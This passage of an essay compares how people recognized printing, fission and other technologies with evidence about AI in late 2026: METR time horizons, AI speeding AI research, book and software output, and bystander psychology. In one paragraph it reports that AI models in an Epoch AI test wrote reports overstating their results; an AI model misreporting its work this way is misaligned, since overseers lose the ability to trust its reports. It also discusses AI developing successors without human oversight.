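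*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces the response to the discovery of fission through 1939. Frisch confirmed the result on 13 January, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr brought the news to the United States. On 25 January a team at Columbia University observed the effect, and one of them, John Dunning, wrote in his notebook, "Here is real atomic energy!" The next day he added that if fission also released neutrons, these could split more atoms and the reaction might sustain itself.

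The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about a nuclear chain reaction since 1933 and had patented the idea. In the last days of 1938, just after fission was discovered in Berlin but before he heard of it, he gave up and asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent. A month later he cabled them to ignore the request. In a letter of 25 January 1939 to the banker Lewis Strauss, quoted in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Fission*, he called the discovery "very sensational". Badash and colleagues report that he was already thinking of bombs.

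Whether a chain reaction was possible now depended on how many neutrons each fission released. In March and April, teams in Paris and New York estimated between 2 and 3.5, which was enough if not too many neutrons escaped. The Paris team published its figure on 22 April. Within a week, two Hamburg chemists had written to the German War Office about an explosive, British officials were trying to secure Belgian uranium, and German officials had decided to obtain all the uranium in Germany.

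Szilard and Albert Einstein then drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed. In the letter, dated 2 August, they warned that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, and asked mainly for someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists. Roosevelt received it on 11 October and ordered action, and a new committee met ten days later.

*Nuclear Fission* (1940), a review in the Bell System Technical Journal, describes the early recognition of fission as unusual. Physicists normally cannot tell which of a year's discoveries was the most important "for ten years at least and perhaps for fifty", but many had felt pretty sure that it was fission within the first few weeks of the year.

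### Which experts still doubted

The physicists quickly agreed that a bomb was conceivable, but they disagreed about whether anyone could build one. When Szilard proposed in February that they keep their results secret, Enrico Fermi, who was also at Columbia, replied "Nuts!", because he thought a chain reaction too unlikely. J. Robert Oppenheimer offered a proof that fission was impossible, but he saw the evidence a few hours later and was soon talking about bombs. In April Bohr told colleagues at Princeton that "it would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb". Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, still thought in September that nobody could make one.

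These doubts were reasonable. Bohr had worked out that slow neutrons mainly split U-235, a rare form that makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and nobody knew how to separate it in quantity. Physicists also thought a bomb would need tons of it, until Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in the spring of 1940 that a few kilograms would do. Bohr was wrong to think that no country would make the effort, but he was largely right about how much effort it would take, since the American project eventually cost two billion dollars.

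### What made fission easy to recognize

Physicists knew in advance which measurement would matter. In 1934, four years before the discovery of fission, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau said that if somebody found a neutron-triggered reaction that released more neutrons, "one is all set". When the teams in Paris and New York measured the neutrons from fission, people in several countries could draw the same conclusion within days. Printing, steam and electricity had no comparable measurement, and AI probably has none either.

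They also already had the idea of an atomic bomb. The chemist Frederick Soddy had warned in 1903 that the earth might be "a storehouse stuffed with explosives", and H. G. Wells had described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, which Szilard had read. Nobody in 1490 seems to have had a comparable idea of how printing would change scholarship.

Only a few laboratories had the equipment and expertise to follow up the discovery of fission, and their members knew one another, so news could reach almost all the relevant scientists by letter or telegram. But even expert groups did not always see the implications. Oppenheimer's colleagues at the California Institute of Technology treated fission as a purely scientific problem and went on with their own work.

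The threat of war made people willing to act on a small chance that fission could produce a bomb. In Britain, the physicists George Thomson and Lawrence Bragg thought fission was much less likely to yield an explosive than a source of power, but that the possibility of an explosive was too important not to investigate. If Germany had been peaceful, the same estimates might have led only to more research papers.

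People recognized the importance of fission quickly, but only once they knew it existed. Fermi's group in Rome began bombarding uranium with neutrons in 1934, and for four years researchers at the best laboratories in Europe mistook the results for new, heavier elements. When Frisch explained fission to Bohr, Bohr exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" *On the belated discovery of fission* (Pearson, 2015) attributes the delay to missteps, misfortune and oversights.

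The physicists also recognized only a fairly narrow part of fission's effects in 1939. They foresaw the bomb, which was a direct effect and changed war rather than most of life. The indirect effects were harder to foresee, even for Szilard, who tried to raise money from companies and friends because he couldn't imagine that the government would, or should, pay for the research. Within a few years governments were paying for much of physics, and scientists had come to depend on them.

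### False alarms about atomic energy

The same field also produced several false hopes. In 1900 the American chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether cyclists would soon light their way with disks of radium. By 1903 newspapers were claiming that an ounce of radium could drive a fifty-horsepower car around the world. Radium does hold a great deal of energy, but it gives it off very slowly, and nobody could speed it up. It was used instead in cancer treatments and on luminous watch dials.

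Hopes rose again in 1932, when John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton split lithium atoms with a machine at Cambridge. One newspaper looked forward to "the complete abolition of irksome manual labour". But only about one proton in a hundred million hit its target, so the machine used far more energy than it released. Ernest Rutherford, who ran their laboratory, said in 1933 that anyone who expected to use atomic energy with the means then available was "talking moonshine".

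Rutherford was right about the machines, though people now remember this as an expert's mistake. He also allowed that he might be wrong. In 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could produce them in quantity with little energy, and three years later neutrons turned out to be the way to release nuclear energy.

The best-known wrong prediction about nuclear power came after the bomb. Strauss, the banker to whom Szilard had written in January 1939, became chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and in the 1950s he often said that nuclear power stations would make electricity too cheap to meter. Szilard had told him in 1939 that nuclear power would probably not be worth its cost. Utilities built the stations, but they still charge for electricity by the meter. Physicists could calculate the energy in a kilogram of uranium, which helped them foresee the bomb,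 but they could not work out from that what a power station would cost to build and run.

Atomic energy therefore caused great excitement at least four times in about fifty years: over radium, the splitting of lithium, fission in 1939 and cheap power in the 1950s. Of the largest claims, only those made in 1939 proved correct, and then only about the bomb. Someone who dismissed all four would have been right three times but would have missed the atomic bomb.

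### Why studying only successes misleads

We know about many of these false alarms because historians researched the background to fission. Few people write histories of unfulfilled hopes, so most lists of past technologies consist of successes.

Studying only the inventions that succeeded can make recognition look easier than it was. Suppose that five of a hundred promising inventions prove transformative. An enthusiast predicts that 23 of the hundred will be transformative and is right about four, while a sceptic dismisses them all. If we study only the five successes, the enthusiast was right 80 percent of the time and the sceptic never was. But only about 17 percent of the enthusiast's 23 predictions came true, and the sceptic was right about 95 of the hundred inventions.

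Studying only successful technologies can therefore make recognition look easier than it is, if we notice the people who were right, such as Filippo de Strata, and forget what else they predicted. It can also make recognition look harder, if we quote doubters such as Rutherford and leave out the times when doubters were right.

Studying only successes also gives a misleading idea of delays. Electricity took forty years to raise productivity, and computers took decades too. These cases can't show that a disappointing technology only needs more time, because they include only technologies that eventually succeeded. To learn how often delayed technologies succeed, we would also need to count the ones that people waited for in vain, and nobody seems to have a good list of them.

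### How printing compares

| Case | Who saw it early | What they went by | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Churchmen, scholars and book dealers | More and cheaper books | Under 20 years for the direct effects; about 170 until Bacon judged the scale |
| Industrial revolution | A merchant and a mill owner | Factories, machines and textile output | 45 years from the patents of 1769 to Colquhoun |
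| Electricity | Probably the firms that built new factories | What a motor on each machine made possible | About 40 years from the first power stations to the rise in productivity |
| Computers | People who used them at work | Computers in everyday use | About ten years from Solow's remark to clear gains in productivity |
| Fission | Nuclear physicists | Energy and neutrons released by each split | Weeks to see that a bomb was conceivable; ten months to reach Roosevelt |

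The delays seem to shrink over time, but this does not show that people are getting better at recognition. The delays for printing, the industrial revolution and fission end when people formed an opinion, while those for electricity and computers end when the effect appeared in statistics, probably long after many people had formed an opinion. There are also only five cases, all of them successes.

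Printing seems typical in most respects. The people who recognized each technology early were close to the field, as Owen was to cotton and Dunning to nuclear physics. They judged it by results they could see, such as the number of books in a shop or the output of a mill. Figures for the whole economy were late or useless in every case where we can check. Better statistics would have helped observers in 1500 less than we might expect, because the economists of 1900 and 1987 had far more data and still could not see the new technology's effect.

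Printing differs from these technologies mainly in how long it took anyone to judge the overall scale of its effects. This may be partly because its largest effects were on religion and learning, which are harder to measure than industrial output. Colquhoun could add up what the mills produced, and physicists could count neutrons, but a scholar in 1500 who suspected that printing was changing how people thought could count only books.

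## What can be seen of AI's effects in late 2026

Observers in late 2026 have much more evidence about AI than a bookseller in 1480 had about printing. They can test what AI systems do, count what people produce with them, and read reports from inside the companies that build them. But the measurements support different conclusions, and which measurements matter most depends partly on what kind of technology AI is.

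### Whether printing is a good comparison

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans made the best-known argument for comparing AI with printing in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, March 2025). They argued that large AI models, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, let people use information that others have gathered, and that it is a mistake to think of the models mainly as intelligent agents. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text, and users can then draw on what the people who wrote it knew. On this view, we should watch for changes in how knowledge spreads and who controls it.

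The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a related view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will spread only as fast as organizations can change. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still be a major one. They distinguish inventing new AI methods, building products with them, and using those products, and they expect the whole process to take decades. On this view, a laboratory result can be astonishing while little changes outside the laboratory, just as factories took forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors.

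Other researchers think both comparisons fail because AI can do research, including research on AI. A printing press could not design a better press, and the nearest equivalent would have been a printed manual that taught more people to cast type. If AI systems can improve their successors, a forecast based on print or electricity could greatly underestimate the speed of change.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, lists self-improvement as one of five tests of whether AI is following the pattern of earlier technologies. The other four are whether its progress can still be forecast, whether safety measures keep up with harms, whether computing power, energy and data still limit it, and whether workers, schools and laws can adapt within years. Makrehchi finds no past technology that broke the pattern, and says that the governance of printing took decades. That understates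 how long it took, because the Church was still revising its rules for printers in 1564.

People who compare AI with printing often don't make clear what they think the two have in common. *AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) proposes that anyone making such a comparison should say which human activity the technology changes, on what principle, and by what mechanism. Its first example is looking something up. A library catalogue points a reader to a source with an author and a place on a shelf. A language model composes an answer from patterns across its training text, so the reader no longer sees where a claim came from, and citations added afterwards only partly restore the link.

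Eisenstein thought printing mattered because it let scholars far apart examine the same page. AI is almost the opposite in this respect, since two people who ask a language model the same question may get different answers.

Qadri and her colleagues also separate effects that follow from a technology's mechanism from effects that depend on what people choose to do with it. They attribute the division of the Church to people's choices, because it depended on translators and on princes who protected reformers. They attribute identical, error-free copying to the mechanism of the press, but Johns and McKitterick showed that this is too simple. Historians mistook reliability for a built-in property of the press, and observers of AI may make the same kind of mistake. The loss of sources in AI answers may prove easier to repair than Qadri and her colleagues expect.

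### Speed, statistics and forecasts from the builders

AI is spreading far faster than printing did. Presses took fifty years to reach about 200 European cities, whereas the number of new ebooks on Amazon tripled in the three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. A fast change is easier to notice, because almost everyone can remember the world before it. But it also makes measurements go out of date quickly, so observers have to keep replacing their tests.

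Observers today also have official statistics, but the effects of earlier technologies appeared late in economy-wide figures, and statisticians mostly count the products that mattered before a new technology arrived.

The people who build AI also predict a transformation, and historians have no comparable forecast from Gutenberg. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". The singularity is the point at which AI improves too fast for anyone to foresee the results. Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) quotes the remark and rejects it. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The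 company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The builders know more about their systems than anyone else, but they gain when customers and investors expect a great deal. Bussi, who worked for a printing firm, was in a similar position when he announced the fall in book prices years before it happened. A seller's claim can be premature and still come true, so independent evidence is worth looking for.

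### What AI systems can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then worked out the task length at which each model fails half the time, called its time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need only minutes.

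*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. That is nearly five doublings in twenty months, or about one every four months. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons are now doubling slightly faster, every 3.6 months.

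The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR's analysis treated the human task times as exact, although some came from only a few attempts and others were estimates for tasks that no tester had finished. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis allowing for this uncertainty, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But if the testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere between 12 and 62.

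Reliable measurements of how long tasks take people are scarcest for the longest tasks, which now matter most. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR had to find longer ones as models improved. It expanded the set to 228 tasks, but METR (2026) acknowledged that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that took eight hours or more.

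Equal multiples of task length are not equal amounts of progress either. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) analysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks and found that thirty-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes early progress look more impressive on METR's curve than it was. The objection hardly affects the growth since March 2025, which started from a time horizon above half an hour.

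A larger uncertainty is whether progress on tasks with answers a computer can check carries over to other work. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and works best on checkable tasks, such as those in coding and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress clearly accelerated on several measures around the time that models trained to reason step by step appeared in 2024. But it warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

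METR has begun to test this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving here as well. METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

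Another measure, the Remote Labor Index, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients paid for. It counts how often an agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times the earlier best score. It reported about 21 percent for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

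This result is more informative about the economy than METR's, because it comes closer to the test of ability in Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. But the index covers only projects that a freelancer can complete on a computer, so even a score of 100 percent would leave much work untested.

### What happens on real tasks

OpenAI has also measured how its agents perform on work its employees give them. *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up OpenAI published on 18 November, covers how much researchers use agents, how researchers spend their time and how many experiments they run. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. It also reports that they handled 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the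 running of finished models.

The futurist and writer Ramez Naam thinks such figures discredit the popular forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time. For the same models, the lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times Google's. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about twelve minutes.

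The gap is real, but measuring it at a success rate of 80 percent exaggerates it. If more than a fifth of the tasks employees assign are impossible as written, no agent can reach 80 percent, however short the tasks, and Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he has received. The gap looks smaller at a success rate of 50 percent. Agents that complete 46 percent of tasks lasting two to four hours have a horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours, though the comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ. If the horizon on real tasks doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's does, a tenfold gap amounts to a delay of about a year. Naam argues that performance on real tasks has been improving much more slowly than that.

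OpenAI's two announcements show how much the measured ability of AI depends on the choice of task. In September it said its system could do some tasks that take a skilled researcher days, and in November it reported that its agents failed at more than half of the tasks that take a few hours. Both can be true, because the September claim was about well-defined tasks and much of a researcher's work is not well defined.

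### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The most important claim about AI in late 2026 is that it has begun to speed up its own development. METR examined Anthropic's research from the inside and published its conclusions on 5 November. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AI capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation leads in less than a year to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help.

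Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say which of them depended on the missing material. It also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The best evidence about AI may be inside a few companies, whereas people could follow the spread of printing by counting presses and books.

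Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the possible feedback loop into steps. More capable models do more research work, this adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces still more capable models. He thinks METR's results show that the first step is much stronger than he had believed. The second step is less certain because experiments also require computing power, which more workers cannot fully replace. A doubling of the pace rules out a lack of computing power having already held research back severely, but it could still do so later. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

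A public test the month before, in October 2026, had less impressive results. The research group Epoch AI asked models to invent an AI training method that performed as well as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already had information about the human method.

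Epoch AI's result is consistent with METR's. AI can double the pace of research by writing code and running experiments while people supply the ideas, and OpenAI says its staff still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. Epoch AI tested the step that people still perform. If AI remains poor at it, the acceleration should slow once everything else has been automated. This human involvement also means that Makrehchi's test of self-improvement has not yet been met, since it requires systems to improve their own development without human oversight.

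The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave more weight to the acceleration and sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November. All the contributors to the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development substantially. Previously, even the contributor who expected it soonest had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

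Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. This is a reason for caution, because the estimate covers a short period and its range of 1.3 to 3 is compatible with anything from a modest gain to a dramatic one. However, their forecasts are more useful than most forecasts about printing because they give ranges and probabilities with dates, which anyone can check within a little over a year.

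### More code than software

Programmers took up AI earlier than most workers, so AI's effects should appear first in software. In a study described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but their software releases by only 30 percent.

The title of Huxiu's Chinese account of the study, *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* ("AI is everywhere, so where is the productivity?", 2026), echoes Solow's remark about computers. According to the article, the three researchers followed 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026. Tools that complete a line of code raised activity by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent.

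The gains shrank at each stage between writing code and releasing a product. Developers using agents that work alongside them produced 741 percent more lines of code, submitted 65 percent more batches of changes for review and released 20 percent more software. People still had to check the code, combine it with the rest of the program and distribute the result. The researchers estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human work, meaning that one is a poor substitute for the other.

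A simple example shows how strong a limit this is. Suppose that code and human review matter equally, and that both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula is:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles while review stays the same, output rises by 21 percent, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result is close to the increase in releases the researchers observed.

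Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same bottleneck with different data. They used 300 million work records from 718 firms to compare firms that had adopted AI tools with firms that had not yet adopted them. Coding became more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to the amount of software produced or to employment. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of the code was sent back for revision.

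People also did not use the additional software much. According to Huxiu, more new apps have appeared since the middle of 2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But in all four stores studied, total use of new apps in their first three months stayed flat. Printers in the 1470s similarly produced more books than they sold.

The small increase in releases is good evidence of AI's current effect, but only weak evidence of its effect in 2028 or later. If human review is the bottleneck, better coding tools will make little further difference, but AI that could review code reliably might raise output a great deal in a short time.

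### Three times as many books

AI's effect on books offers the closest comparison with early printing. Reimers and Waldfogel's *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026) studies a sample of more than 330,000 of the ten million ebooks that Amazon released between 2020 and 2025. NBER's summary of an earlier version, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), reports that monthly releases rose from about 100,000 in 2020–22 to more than 300,000 by late 2025.

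To find out how much of this came from AI, they ran detection software on over 50,000 titles. It found almost no AI text in books released before 2023. The share of new books with some AI text was 30 percent in 2023, 45 percent in 2024 and more than 60 percent in 2025.

Reimers and Waldfogel judged a book's quality by how many readers had rated it, after adjusting for its time on sale. Books with AI text received 61 percent fewer ratings than others in the same category and month, and most found very few readers. Perotti's complaint about faulty printed books would apply to many of them. But because there were three times as many new books, the number of moderately successful ones also rose. The 500th most popular new book in a category was better than before, although the top 200 were not.

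They then estimated consumer surplus, the value readers got from new books beyond what they paid. Tripling the number of new books raised it only slightly. AI books added 0.4 percent in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure ranges from 3.2 to 9.8 percent, depending on how readily people are assumed to replace one book with another.

Much of the difference in quality comes from who uses AI. In a second sample, which followed individual authors, AI books from 2023 received 89 percent fewer ratings than other books. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the gap was about 35 percent. That gap has since narrowed, apparently because the technology improved rather than because authors got better at using it.

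Someone who relied on official registers would have missed the whole increase. US copyright registrations for texts were 152,000 in 2020 and 156,000 in 2024. The number of new ISBNs, the standard codes that identify books, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. People who self-publish ebooks often apply for neither. Catalogues of early editions similarly understate large orders of indulgences.

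The comparison with printing is close but not exact. Gutenberg made it cheaper to copy a text, and early printers mostly copied old ones that people already wanted. Ebooks had made copying almost free before AI arrived, and AI has made writing cheap. Readers in 2025 already had more books than they could finish, unlike scholars in 1480, who could not get enough. This may be why so many new titles added so little value, and it suggests that the number of books is a worse guide to AI's importance than it was to printing's.

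### Productivity and jobs

Economy-wide figures show little about AI's effects so far. US productivity growth has picked up, but given Syverson's doubts about the timing, economists cannot yet attribute any particular share of the acceleration to AI.

The software results show how hard AI's contribution would be to find. If software made up 2 percent of an economy, and AI raised software output by 30 percent over four years with the same staff, the whole economy would be 0.6 percent larger, a gain of about 0.15 percent a year. That is a hundred times as much as printing added in the earlier example, but ordinary fluctuations could still hide it. The estimate is also probably too high, because it values each additional release as highly as the old ones, even though people hardly used the new apps. To reach the productivity threshold that Brynjolfsson and colleagues set for transformative AI,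 an economy would need large gains in many sectors at once.

Evidence on jobs is mixed and comes mostly from studies of single occupations. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, employment did not change in proportion to the gains in coding. Reimers and Waldfogel find that authors who were publishing before ChatGPT have released more books since 2024, so the increase in new titles has not driven them out. They contrast this with research showing that AI sharply displaced images made without it in a large stock-image market, and that established artists who drew in anime and manga styles produced less after image generators appeared.

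AI seems to displace people fastest where customers do not care who did the work. Buyers of stock images, for example, usually want any picture that fits, while readers may want a particular author. Scribes likewise kept the customers who preferred manuscripts after printing arrived.

### Which signals each side treats as decisive

By late 2026 nearly all the dramatic changes were in leading signals, the ones that move before a technology's wider effects arrive.

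| Signal | Reading by late 2026 | Timing | Who gives it most weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons on checkable tasks | Up to 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | Leading | People who expect AI to automate research soon |
| Pace of AI research at Anthropic | About twice the earlier rate | Leading | The AI Futures Project and Mowshowitz |
| Inventing a training method unaided | At most 15 percent of the human gain for models new to it | Leading | People who doubt that AI can replace researchers soon |
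| Freelance projects done to a professional standard | 41.3 percent, up from 2.5 percent | Leading | People who define transformative AI by ability |
| Success on employees' own tasks | 46 percent of tasks of two to four hours | Leading | Naam |
| Software releases and use of new apps | Releases up 30 percent, use flat | Lagging | People who see AI as a normal technology |
| Value of new books to readers | Up 7 percent | Lagging | People who see AI as a cultural technology |
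| Productivity of the whole economy | Faster growth, cause unclear | Lagging | Economists who define transformative AI by growth |

Each side can explain the evidence the other relies on. If AI is a normal technology, capabilities should run far ahead of use, so a horizon of 100 hours would not by itself lead Narayanan and Kapoor to expect rapid change. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. If AI will soon automate research, economic statistics may show little effect until shortly before a drastic change, so slow growth in software releases would not reassure the AI Futures Project. Both views predict the very capable systems and small economic effects that observers see in late 2026.

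The view of AI as a cultural technology is harder to test. On this view, AI's most important effects would be on how people find information and decide whom to believe, and there is no agreed way to measure either. Ebook sales reflect only a small part of these effects. As with print, historians may find the clearest evidence in habits that people did not think to record at the time.

Changes in the work that people still do between AI's output and a finished result could show which of the two main views is right. If software releases still have to wait for human reviewers, and models still cannot invent good training methods, AI should spread at about the pace Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If AI takes over both tasks, the number of releases should start to rise in line with the amount of code, and research should keep accelerating even when companies add little computing power. The AI Futures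 Project expects AI to take over these tasks in 2027. If people still choose the ideas and check the results by early 2028, its forecast will have been wrong, although forecasts that put the same change later could still be right.

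## Why noticing does not lead straight to action

By late 2026, most people who follow AI have noticed that it is changing fast, whatever they expect it to lead to. But people who notice a danger may not act on it. They look to see how others react, and they see the drawbacks of acting early more clearly than the benefits.

### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment on how people respond to an ambiguous danger. They had students fill in questionnaires in a small room, released white smoke through a wall vent, and waited up to six minutes to see whether anyone would leave to report it.

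Seventy-five percent of the students who were alone reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only 38 percent of the groups, according to *Bystander Apathy*. If the three had decided independently, each as likely to act as a student alone, someone would have reported it in about 98 percent of the groups (1 − 0.25³). In a third version, one student sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, and only one student in ten reported it. Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room* quotes the psychologists' description of the other nine, who coughed, rubbed their eyes and went on with their questionnaires. The samples were small, with eight groups of three, but the differences were very large.

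The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people are privately worried but each stays calm because the others look calm. Everyone tries to look composed while checking the others for signs of alarm, so the group appears to have decided that the smoke is harmless even though no one in it has.

The evidence that these students were privately worried is weaker than this explanation suggests. In an essay for AI Impacts, Grace (2021) quotes what they told the psychologists afterwards. Those who stayed said they had taken the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Most said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. Latané and Darley concluded that company had changed how the students interpreted the smoke. If so, other people's calm can stop someone from recognizing a danger,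 as well as from acting on it.

Embarrassment cannot be the whole explanation either. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, participants heard what sounded like someone having a seizure in another room. They were less likely to help, and on average took more than three times as long to react, when they believed that others could hear it too, even though those others could not have seen what they did. People may leave a problem to someone else when they know that others are aware of it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

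Groups sometimes do act. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of real street conflicts in three places. At least one bystander intervened about 90 percent of the time, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. A fight is much easier to interpret than smoke from a vent, so both findings may be right. AI in 2026 is more like the smoke, because experts disagree about what the same measurements mean.

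### No fire alarm for AI

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, applied the smoke experiment to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, because most alarms are false. But an alarm creates common knowledge, which means that everyone hears it, knows that the others have heard it, knows that the others know this too, and so on. People can then leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky argued that nothing would create common knowledge about AGI before AGI existed.

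Yudkowsky's case was partly historical. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first one. Yudkowsky thought that if these men could not tell how close they were, people outside the leading project were unlikely to do better. Researchers also judge how hard a problem is by the tools they have, although better tools can make the same problem easy within a few years.

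Yudkowsky also described a conference panel at which most of the well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One predicted that programs would not reach 80 or 90 percent on a test of resolving ambiguous sentences, where the best result was then between 50 and 60 percent. A few months later, the best result was around 70 percent. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's confidence about the coming decades did not come from any model of how the field was progressing.

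He therefore thought that anyone waiting for a clear sign would wait until it was too late. For people who felt too uncertain to act, he suggested imagining that everyone else also gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by a certain date and agreed on what to do. If acting would then feel easy, their hesitation had more to do with other people than with uncertainty about the date.

His use of fission is somewhat selective, because other physicists were already taking the idea of a bomb seriously while Fermi still doubted that a chain reaction was possible.

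### Grace's reply

Katja Grace agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but not with his account of fire alarms, which often fail to get people moving. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment with an added alarm, people sitting with actors still stayed where they were. When a Woolworths in Manchester burned in 1979, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

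Grace thinks that when alarms work, they mostly do so for ordinary reasons. They wake people up, the noise is unbearable, or a school or employer requires everyone to leave. They also give a nervous person something to point to besides their own judgement. Other evidence can also do this to some extent, without having to convince everyone at once. For example, a worried person can cite a survey Grace helped run, in which the median machine learning researcher put a 5 percent chance on an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI.

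Grace also pointed out that people have acted on other risks without any single alarm. A small group of scientists had worried for some time that certain industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for the theory in 1976. Several countries then banned the gases. Concern about recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms, spread from a few researchers to a conference of the whole field. Grace expects worry about AI to grow the same way, as one person mentions it cautiously, a second agrees, and each finds it a little easier to say more.

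Her last objection was that fear of looking frightened may not be what holds people back. They may just dislike standing out, which also makes it hard to wear a cape in public or be the first to dance, though neither is dangerous. Groups may even judge risks better than individuals do, because their members talk one another out of needless worry. And many people readily express fears that their political side shares.

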